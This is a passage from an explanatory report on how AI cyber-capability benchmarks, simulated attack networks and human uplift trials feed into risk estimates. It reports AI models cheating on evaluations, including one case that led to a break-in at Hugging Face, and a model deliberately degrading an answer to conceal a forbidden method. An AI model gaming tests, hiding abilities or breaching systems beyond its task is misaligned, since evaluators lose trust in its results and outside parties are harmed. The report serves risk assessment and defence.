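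The method will be harder to apply to biological risk for two reasons. Murray and colleagues expect fewer people to know both biology and AI than both cybersecurity and AI, and recruiting was already difficult for the cyber study. Baseline rates are also harder to estimate. Criminals attack companies with ransomware every day, but there have been so few biological attacks in recent years that the record sets only an upper limit on how often they occur. If the true baseline could be anything from one attack in 50 years to one in 1,000, then even if we knew that an AI system exactly doubled the rate, the new rate could be anything from one in 25 years to one in 500, still a twentyfold range.

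## How closely benchmark tasks resemble real attacks

The experts in SaferAI's pilot saw the same benchmark results but disagreed about what those results meant for a real attack. Tests differ from attacks in several ways, each of which tends to bias a risk estimate. Some differences make a test easier than the attack it represents, so the score overstates the attacker's chances. Others keep the test from revealing abilities that a determined attacker would draw out of the model.

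### Tests that are easier than attacks

Capture-the-flag puzzles are designed to be solvable. Production software may have no flaw that an attacker can exploit, and it has layers of protection that puzzles usually lack. Even tests on real software may remove some of these protections. Anthropic's 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model had to take control of an outdated version of the Firefox browser. The testers left out the sandbox that confines a compromised page, along with other defences. An analyst who used the resulting score as the chance of breaking into a Firefox user's computer would overestimate the risk.

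The size of this bias depends on the target. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability, plus four false alarms, in curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries. Other AI tools had already searched it. A small company with outdated software may be an easier target than a puzzle written to challenge experts, in which case the puzzle score understates the model's ability to attack that company.

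Most benchmarks also have no defender. An AI that fails an attempt loses only time and money, whereas a real intruder may set off an alarm and prompt the victim to fix the weakness. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by the testing company Irregular, contrasts two kinds of attacker. A state group that targets one sensitive system may get very few tries and face political fallout if it is caught, so a test without a defender overestimates its chances. A criminal group that attacks many poorly monitored companies can move on after each failure, so the test overestimates its chances by less.

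Benchmark tasks also give the AI a clear goal and usually indicate that a solution exists. In *BountyBench* (2025), the best system exploited 67.5% of the vulnerabilities when it was told which one to attack. When systems had to find the vulnerability themselves, the best success rate was 12.5%. The higher figure could suit a scenario in which criminals use publicly known flaws, but it would overstate their chances about fivefold if they had to discover a new one.

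Real attacks also consist of many connected tasks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* introduces a benchmark of longer scenarios because isolated tasks omit the uncertainty of a real campaign and how each stage depends on earlier ones. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs on this benchmark, although the same model solved every Cybench puzzle that Anthropic gave it. The tasks differ in difficulty as well as length, so the links between tasks may not explain the whole gap. A risk model already accounts for part of the gap by multiplying the steps' probabilities, but it will still overestimate success if small mistakes at one step make the next one harder. Testing tasks in isolation can also understate a model's ability. The security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which a test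 that scores each flaw separately would not show.

### Steps and attackers that benchmarks leave out

In many attacks, the attacker first deceives an employee, a step for which Murray and colleagues had no benchmark. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's researchers say that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their approach, and that some experts considered a task irrelevant to the step they had to estimate. If an analyst leaves a step at its baseline because no benchmark covers it, the model will understate the risk wherever AI helps with that step.

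*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) cites the security researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. For these scams, a benchmark that rewards convincing emails would rank AI systems by a skill the attackers don't want.

Cybench and BountyBench also test an AI system working alone. AI developers have documented many attackers who instead ask a chat assistant for help with small technical problems. To test this use, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 realistic questions and gave them to three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55% correctly, GPT-4 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33%. A skilled attacker can recognise a wrong answer and ask again, so testing the AI alone may understate what the two can do together. A novice may not notice the mistake, so the same score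 may overstate what a novice can do with the AI. Controlled trials with people measure the difference directly.

### Flawed and leaked tasks

Mistakes in a benchmark can bias a score either way. Anthropic found that its Cybench grading had marked some correct solutions as wrong, which made earlier scores too low. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of the 898 real vulnerabilities in its benchmark permit the kind of attack the test demands. A system that scores 60% may therefore be close to the highest possible score, and an analyst who takes the 40% failure rate at face value could underestimate it.

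Leaked solutions inflate benchmark scores. A system can complete a task without the skill the task should measure if the solution was in its training data or if it can find the solution online during the test. Cybench is exposed to this problem because its tasks are public and come from past competitions.

An AI system may also try to cheat. In a later article on software vulnerabilities, Epoch AI (2026) describes a case that OpenAI reported in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, by chaining together at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. A score gained by cheating is weak evidence of how well a model can do the benchmark's tasks, but the break-in was itself strong evidence of ability. Epoch AI adds that experts and benchmarks had already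 suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack. The test results did transfer to real systems in this case, though one incident cannot show how often they will.

### Ability that a test fails to bring out

Evaluators usually stop a run after a fixed number of steps or tokens, the units of text a language model processes. Irregular points out that failing a task after $10,000 of computing means something very different from failing it after $2. Outside testers who examined Mythos Preview for Anthropic found that its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so their results are a lower bound on its performance.

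The same problem affects estimates of progress. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate had been eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so an attacker willing to use more tokens might complete longer tasks. A speaker in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* describes another approach, in which evaluators choose one hard task and work with a model to see what it would take to solve it.

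Scores also depend on how attempts are counted. Anthropic reports the average success rate of single attempts on Cybench, while OpenAI counts a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A system that succeeds on 30% of attempts would score 30% under the first rule and, if its attempts are independent, almost 99% under the second.

A request's wording also affects whether a model complies. Lukošiūtė and Swanda compared openly criminal requests from an older test set, HarmBench, with their own neutrally worded questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 8% of the HarmBench requests and 93% of the neutral questions, and GPT-4 with 13% and 99%. An evaluator who used only openly criminal requests would badly underestimate the help available to an attacker who words questions carefully.

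A model that recognises a test could distort the results further. It might hide an ability, which would make the estimate too low, or attempt an attack because it thinks the target is fictional, which could make the estimate too high. Anthropic gives a related example from an early version of Mythos Preview. After accidentally obtaining the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method, the model reasoned that its submission should not be too accurate. Anthropic says such concealment was very rare and that it found no clear cases in the final version. The example shows that a model can deliberately make an answer worse, which the score alone would not reveal. It doesn't show that the model hid any cyber ability.

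### Why ability is not the same as risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, then at Cisco, criticize cyber evaluations mainly because even a perfect test of ability would leave most of the terms in the risk formula unknown. They say evaluators identify a hazard when they choose a capability to test. The score then helps estimate how often attackers will use that capability, since they prefer reliable tools, but it gives no information about the consequences.

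Attackers are more likely to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it enables attacks by people who could not have carried them out before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although language models can write persuasive emails cheaply and ChatGPT had been released in November 2022. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck, but acknowledge that attackers may have been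 slow to adopt the technology.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also applied their questions to the chat assistants they had tested, which had complied with about 90% of the requests and answered correctly about half the time. They nevertheless judged the risk to be moderate, because the assistants sped up known techniques, did not greatly reduce costs and still required technical knowledge.

They discuss the objection that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. They agree that any list of risk factors will be incomplete but reply that researchers still have to set priorities. Another weakness is that their verdict of "moderate" is itself an expert judgement. Their framework calls for estimates of how many attackers would use an assistant and how much damage would follow, but they did not make those estimates. Their models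 and misuse data are also from early 2025 or before, which makes them weak evidence about the risk from current systems. But the argument that a score covers only part of the formula does not depend on how capable AI is. Swanda later co-authored SaferAI's December study, an attempt to estimate the missing parts.

### Google DeepMind's tests of expensive steps

A month after that critique, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) proposed choosing tests according to what makes real attacks difficult. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The record draws on how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Google's model, Gemini, so it may miss attackers whom Google did not identify or who used other systems.

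They used this record and databases of past incidents to select seven types of attack: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, exploiting previously unknown vulnerabilities, and two common ways of attacking websites. They favoured attacks that were frequent, severe and likely to benefit from AI, then divided each type into seven phases.

To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues combined records of real breaches with a survey of ten offensive security experts at Google. The survey covered 13 major attacks since 2010, and each expert studied two. For every phase, the experts estimated any direct expenses and the number of days a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat the phase without AI. The researchers converted the labour into dollars at $500,000 a year. The table shows how often each phase reached their 10% threshold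 for a bottleneck.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the attack tools | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Achieving the final objective | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling the compromised system | 3 | 6% |
| Installing malicious software | 2 | 3% |

The dollar figures are not robust. The SolarWinds espionage campaign alone raised the average cost of the final objective from $16,500 to $525,000. A criminal group may also pay far less for labour than Google does.

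The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 puzzles from an outside company. The company had never published them, which reduced the risk of leaks. Some puzzles required the model to avoid detection or attack a small simulated network, as well as exploit flaws. The model could issue up to 30 commands per puzzle. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial puzzles, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. It often made simple errors in its commands or repeated small variations of a plan that had already failed.

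Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of the puzzles on avoiding detection, 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that the AI of the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale. They also concluded that most cyber evaluations concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglect reconnaissance, evasion and staying inside a network. The conclusion about breakthrough capabilities is out of date, because the model was far weaker than current systems and 30 commands is a tight limit.

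The researchers planned to produce a "cost differential score" showing how much a model reduces the cost of an attack, but they published only success rates and a chart of the phases where AI might lower costs, without dollar amounts. The survey still helps interpret the success rates. The model did best at avoiding detection, which Rodriguez and colleagues link mainly to installing malicious software and controlling the compromised system. These two phases together took about 10% of an attack's resources, so even if AI made them free, the average attack would cost only about a tenth less, whereas halving the cost of preparing the attack tools would save 18%.

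### Cost or probability

That comparison also shows that the resources a phase takes don't reflect what an attacker loses by failing at it. Evasion takes few resources, but an attacker who fails at it may lose everything invested in the earlier phases. Including a probability of success for the phase accounts for that risk.

Probabilities from tests have their own problem, however, because evaluators measure success per run and many attackers can try again. Irregular therefore recommends that they also report the expected cost per success:

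expected cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

On one of its cryptography tasks, a leading model of late 2025 succeeded in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average, which many criminals could afford. A harder task, in which the AI had to move between machines and use a recently disclosed flaw, had a success rate of 4.16% and an expected cost of $965.

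The two units are connected. If *p* is the chance of success in one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An analyst can't use a success rate from a test as a step probability without deciding how many attempts the attacker gets. At the 1.7% success rate, an attacker has a 1.7% chance with one attempt and a 5% chance with three attempts before the defender reacts. An attacker who can spend $1,000 without being noticed gets 262 attempts and has a 99% chance. The figures for multiple attempts assume that the attempts are independent, so they are too high if the AI keeps failing for the same reason.

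Systems with similar success rates can also differ greatly in cost. On Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a test of finding and fixing security bugs, the eight best systems on 5 November 2026 scored between 75% and 80%, but their costs ranged from 5 cents to $5.11 per task. For an attacker with a fixed budget and many targets, that hundredfold difference could matter much more than five percentage points of accuracy.

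Irregular acknowledges that costs in a test may not match an attacker's. Prices fall over time, skilled groups may build more efficient tools, and active defences can make each success more expensive. The risk formula also has no term for cost, so an analyst has to judge how many more attempts or attackers a lower cost would bring. Cost per success is the more informative measurement for a step that attackers can repeat freely, but the probability of success on the first attempt matters more where one failure ends the attack.

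### Saturated benchmarks

A saturated benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best systems, because they solve nearly all of it. When Murray and colleagues modelled saturation in 2025, neither of their benchmarks was saturated yet.

AI has since reached that level on Cybench. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview attempted 35 of the 40 tasks and solved each one in all ten trials. Limits in Anthropic's testing infrastructure prevented it from attempting the other five. Anthropic now considers the benchmark too easy to be informative about leading models.

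Developers do not appear to have published BountyBench scores for 2026 systems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page lists results for ten AI agents, the same number as in the 2025 paper. Epoch AI's June 2026 compilation of roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks does not include BountyBench.

| Benchmark | Task | 2025 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve security puzzles | 55% | 100% of 35 tasks (Mythos Preview) |
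| BountyBench | Find a vulnerability | 12.5% | No published score found |
| BountyBench | Exploit a vulnerability | 67.5% | No published score found |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | – | 83% (Mythos Preview) |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a multi-stage attack | 0% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 36.7% (Mythos 5) |

Current systems would probably do much better on BountyBench than those of 2025, given their progress on other tests with real vulnerabilities. But saturation, as Murray and colleagues used the term, covers both benchmarks, and the evidence confirms it only for Cybench. An analyst can justify using the experts' highest Cybench estimates for today's best systems, but using their highest BountyBench estimates would be a guess.

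Saturation also prevents a risk model from reflecting further progress. Because the experts' estimates stop at the hardest Cybench task, every factor linked to Cybench will have the same value for Mythos Preview and all more capable successors. Epoch AI describes a similar effect in public debate, where some people concluded that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview partly because both scored near the top of older benchmarks, even though newer ones showed a large gap.

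A benchmark can saturate well below 100% if some of its tasks are impossible or badly worded. Epoch AI suspects this of CyberGym, where it estimates that about 5% of task descriptions are too vague to identify the right vulnerability. Scores in the 80s or low 90s could then reflect the wording of the tasks more than the systems' ability.

Developers are replacing the old tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Irregular released a new benchmark of offensive tasks in June and that other companies are building similar ones. It also quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." SaferAI's method requires experts to estimate the risk again at each level of a replacement benchmark.

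Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into one index, so that new tests can extend the scale as old ones reach their limit. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. But an index is better for tracking overall progress than for estimating a step in an attack. An expert can consider how a particular puzzle resembles malware development, but an index score doesn't correspond to any task in a real attack.

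### The price of realism

More realistic tasks would reduce many of these mismatches, but they are expensive. Irregular's cryptography task cost $3.81 per run, while the more complex task cost $40.18, in part because the AI could take ten times as many steps. At a success rate of 4.16%, evaluators would need about 240 runs of the more complex task, costing nearly $10,000, to observe ten successes.

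Evaluators who put more resources into each task can usually include fewer tasks, which makes the results noisier. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one of 12 hard puzzles, a success rate of 8% with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 38%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda likewise say that their emphasis on quality kept their question set too small for firm statistical conclusions.

Realistic tests are also harder to share. A working attack on current software could help criminals, and published tasks can leak into training data. Keeping the tasks secret avoids both problems but prevents outsiders from checking the results. Epoch AI, for example, used scores from a private benchmark by the security company XBOW but could not confirm the benchmark's details.

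A realistic test covers only one kind of target. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview made 250 attempts from 50 different starting points, but almost every success relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better than it had with them present, apparently because it stopped working on flaws it could not exploit. The 250 attempts are therefore good evidence about one version of one browser, but much weaker evidence about software in general. To use the result in a scenario that covers thousands of companies, an analyst would still have to judge how typical that browser is of the systems those companies run.

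## Simulated attacks on realistic networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which an AI system can safely attempt a multi-step attack. Unlike in most benchmarks, each step depends on the earlier ones, so the system has to work with whatever it has already obtained, including the results of its own mistakes. Evaluators can therefore measure how often the system succeeds at each step given success at the previous ones, as the risk formula requires. They can also record how far each run got before it stopped.

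Linking the steps makes the test much harder because small failure rates accumulate. A model with a 96% chance of completing each of 32 steps would finish the whole attack only about 27% of the time.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the attack runs from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network and would take a human about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, works alone, and can use up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the network has about 20 machines in four sections and that a full run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85.

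In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each successful attempt completed all 32 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level puzzles, which test one skill at a time.

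In May, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

### A harder range

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that its designers did not deliberately build in a route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range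 and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

Two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardened cyber range by December. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed; an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

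AISI describes these results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models might prove more capable with a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance. But the results don't set a minimum for how often a real attacker would succeed, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network.

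A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. An analyst can therefore use the results to estimate what an attacker could do once inside the network, but not the attacker's chance of getting in. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

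Evaluators also need to check for cheating before they count a run as a success. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### From run counts to a probability

To use these results in a risk model, an analyst has to turn a count such as three in ten into a probability with a range around it. A simple method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test. After *s* successes in *n* runs, the updated estimate is a beta distribution, the kind of curve that SaferAI fits to its experts' answers about probabilities. Its mean is

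mean = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Three successes in ten runs give 4/12, or 33%. The table applies the same method to the other results.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 33% | 11% to 61% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 58% | 31% to 83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 33% | 11% to 61% |
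| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 33% | 11% to 61% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 92% | 74% to 99.8% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 93% | 75% to 99.8% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a good deal, but with these priors there is about a 90% chance that the newer checkpoint's true success rate on The Last Ones is higher. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence of improvement.

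A Monte Carlo simulation can draw values from these curves just as it does from an expert's. Suppose a range covers steps 2 and 3 of the earlier worked example, in which criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and have a 50% chance of passing step 1. At baseline, they complete the remaining two steps 10% of the time, and expected harm is $10 million a year. If they gave those steps to a model that succeeds 33% of the time, expected harm would be $33 million, with a 95% interval from $11 million to $61 million. That interval reflects only the uncertainty from the small number of runs. With 30 successes in 100 runs, it would narrow to about $22 million to $40 million.

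However, the increase from $10 million to $33 million is not a measured uplift, because the 10% describes criminals attacking real companies and the 33% describes a model working alone on a simulated network. To measure uplift, evaluators would have to test human attackers on the same simulated network with and without AI. The 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones cannot replace this test, because it estimates how long a person would need, not how often a typical criminal would succeed.

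### Where the runs stop

A single success rate also does not show which part of the attack is difficult. The steps of The Last Ones form a sequence, so a run that stops at step 20 has completed the first 19. An analyst can divide the steps into groups and count how many runs reached each group and how many of those completed it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, divides the 32 steps into nine milestones. Such groups are easier than single steps to match to the steps of a risk model, which usually describes an attack in much less detail than a range does.

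The table shows the calculation for four groups of eight steps. The stopping points are invented, but they are consistent with the April results for Mythos Preview, which were three complete runs out of ten and an average of 22 steps.

| Steps | Runs that reached the group | Runs that completed it | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 10 | 9 | 83% | 59% to 98% |
| 9–16 | 9 | 7 | 73% | 44% to 93% |
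| 17–24 | 7 | 4 | 56% | 24% to 84% |
| 25–32 | 4 | 3 | 67% | 28% to 95% |

Every failure leaves fewer runs to test the later steps. Only four runs reach the last group of steps here, so the interval for its success rate covers most of the possible values. To estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points, evaluators would need roughly 70 runs that reach the group. If four in ten runs do, evaluators would have to start about 180. At $85 a run, this would cost around $15,000, which a government institute could afford, though newer models may be more expensive.

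Sometimes no run reaches the steps of interest. AISI reports that the April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the range's ordinary IT systems. The failure is therefore almost no evidence of how well the model could attack industrial equipment. If an analyst had entered a low probability for the industrial steps, readers could have mistaken it for a measurement.

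The choice of prior also matters more as the number of groups grows. The four means in the table multiply to 22%, whereas the same ten runs gave 33% when treated as a single result. A uniform prior on each group has a mean of 50%, so four of them imply a 6% chance of completing the whole attack before anyone has run a test. Dividing the attack into more groups would lower the estimate further without any new evidence. To avoid this, the analyst should choose group priors whose means multiply to a plausible probability for the whole attack.

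Evaluators could collect more data on late steps by starting some runs partway through. They could copy the network's state from earlier runs that got that far, to avoid giving the model an unrealistically perfect start. Some real attackers may also begin partway. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that used the progress another model had already made, which saved time and money. A risk model that assumes every attacker must complete every early step would leave out such cases.

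GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it cannot tell from its records of progress whether a model stalled because it lacked a skill needed at a particular step or because it could not keep a long attack going. The reason matters for predicting performance on other networks. A missing skill might not matter on a network that doesn't require it, or if a human helped at that point, whereas poor long-term planning would lower the success rate of late steps almost everywhere.

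A run may also stop because it has used all its tokens. An analyst who counts this as a failure at the current step will underestimate an attacker who can buy more tokens. It is better to record the run as unfinished and state the token budget alongside the probability.

### What the success rate depends on

The intervals above cover variation between runs on one network but not differences between networks, which can be much larger. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% success rate across a set of cyber ranges. AISI also tested that model on The Last Ones, which no model finished before Mythos Preview.

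On a given network, a model may succeed on nearly every attempt or almost none, as the Zero Energy results suggest. If a model always succeeds at some companies and never at others, retrying an attack on the same company doesn't help, and the earlier formula for independent attempts would overstate the risk. Evaluators would have to test many networks, not just do more runs on one range, to learn how far this is true of companies in general.

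AISI's networks are also unlike most real ones. Zero Energy is small, has no real users or accumulated old equipment, and keeps all its systems on site, while most organisations now use cloud services. It is hard to judge whether these differences make the results overstate or understate the risk to real networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He also warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

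The token budget also affects the result. On The Last Ones, models were still making progress as they approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects larger budgets to help recent models most. A fixed limit may therefore understate the difference between older and newer models.

The models worked without a human operator, so the results fit a scenario in which an attacker gives the AI a target and leaves it alone. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

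An attacker who uses a public version of a closed model must also get past the safeguards that AISI disabled for Zero Energy. Safeguards are less of an obstacle with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested by mid-2026, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. An analyst could use that lag to estimate when an ability will become available without effective safeguards. But the comparison rests on a few ranges, and AISI does not use it to forecast whether open-weight models will match the later jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

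### Adding defenders

Like most benchmarks, The Last Ones has no active defenders. It also has no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore says the result shows that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Zero Energy adds automated protection on individual machines, but no security team, human or AI, responds to an intrusion. AISI also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. The two Astra models succeeded despite the remaining protection. Measuring how much that protection slowed them would require runs on the same network without it.

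The run times give a rough idea of how many attacks a security team could have stopped. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and half of its runs took longer than about 15 hours. A team that removed the intruder within five hours would have stopped all 12 runs, and one that took 15 hours would have stopped about half. An analyst with data on how quickly companies respond to intrusions could use these times to adjust the success rate. This adjustment would assume that the model keeps the same pace, but it might slow down to avoid notice, or an attacker might run several copies at once to finish sooner.

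Evading detection may be a weak point for models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion tasks, up from 51%. If an attack required the model to evade detection at three separate points, with a 52% chance of success at each, it would pass all three only 14% of the time. The 14% is only an illustration, because success on an evasion task isn't the same as going unnoticed by a particular company. Still, the scores are a reason not to assume that stealth improves as fast as other skills.

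Irregular also found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, although the same model succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardened network. Evaluators evidently use "hardened" for different levels of protection, so risk modellers need a description of the defences before they can use either result.

Researchers have started to test AI attackers against AI defenders. One team had AI agents imitate five known hacking groups on two simulated networks, one corporate and one military, both with monitoring software and active AI defenders. In each of the ten experiments on the corporate network, the attackers compromised between 2 and 12 machines, so the defenders did not keep them out. However, compromising a few machines is easier than completing a whole attack, and the team designed the experiments to study whether investigators can still identify attackers by their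 methods. The results do not show how much defenders reduce attackers' success rate.

RAND recommends that cyber evaluations include active defenders, and AISI said in April that it would develop ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. To estimate the effect of defence, evaluators should run the same model on the same network with and without defenders, keeping the starting position and budget fixed. They would also need more runs than usual. If defenders cut the success rate from 60% to 30%, evaluators would need about 40 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

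## Controlled trials of people with and without AI

AISI's ranges show what an AI system can do alone, but in many scenarios a person carries out the attack and uses the AI for help. An uplift study measures the value of that help by comparing how often people succeed at the same task with and without AI.

Researchers can report the result of such a trial as a risk difference, a risk ratio or an odds ratio, which are easy to confuse. If 40% of participants succeed without AI and 60% succeed with it, the risk difference is 20 percentage points and the risk ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise from 0.67 to 1.5, so the odds ratio is 2.25. The risk formula multiplies probabilities, so an analyst needs the risk ratio. Entering the odds ratio instead overstates the uplift, especially where success is common.

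### Why chance should decide who gets the AI

In March 2026 Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, published results from a three-day hacking contest. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a comparison of 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams had weaker results.

However, nobody had assigned the AI to teams at random, so the 120 teams may have been more skilled, more motivated or better funded than the others. The comparison cannot separate those advantages from the effect of the AI. If researchers assign people at random, the two groups will be alike on average, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. Any remaining differences are due to chance, and a confidence interval shows how large their effect could be.

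### Choices that decide what the result means

Participants should resemble the attacker in the scenario. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's trial of a model before its release. The researchers mostly recruited people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. They left out more skilled people partly because companies' safety rules mainly concern attackers whom AI would newly enable. They also thought existing expertise would inflate the measured effect, but this reason is weaker because a control group of equally skilled people would show what they can do unaided. A risk model also needs estimates for attackers who already have training, and this trial cannot supply them.

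The comparison group usually has internet access. A group with no resources would make AI look more useful than it is, because any attacker can search the web. But search engines now show AI summaries, so researchers have to block these to get the no-AI baseline needed for a risk model. A company deciding whether to release a new model may instead want to compare it with the AI that attackers can already use.

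Time and training matter too. Amazon's participants had six hours to write a plan from scratch. Participants in the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had 39 sessions of four hours each. They all took the same four-hour course on using language models before the researchers formed the groups. If only the AI group had taken it, the trial would have measured the effect of the course as well.

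Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, so their result applies to attackers who have got past the safeguards or never faced any.

Whether a trial finds a benefit from AI can depend on which outcome it measures. AISI tested people on four workplace tasks and found that those with AI scored 25% more points on average, but it found no significant difference in how long they took.

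### Eight weeks in a laboratory

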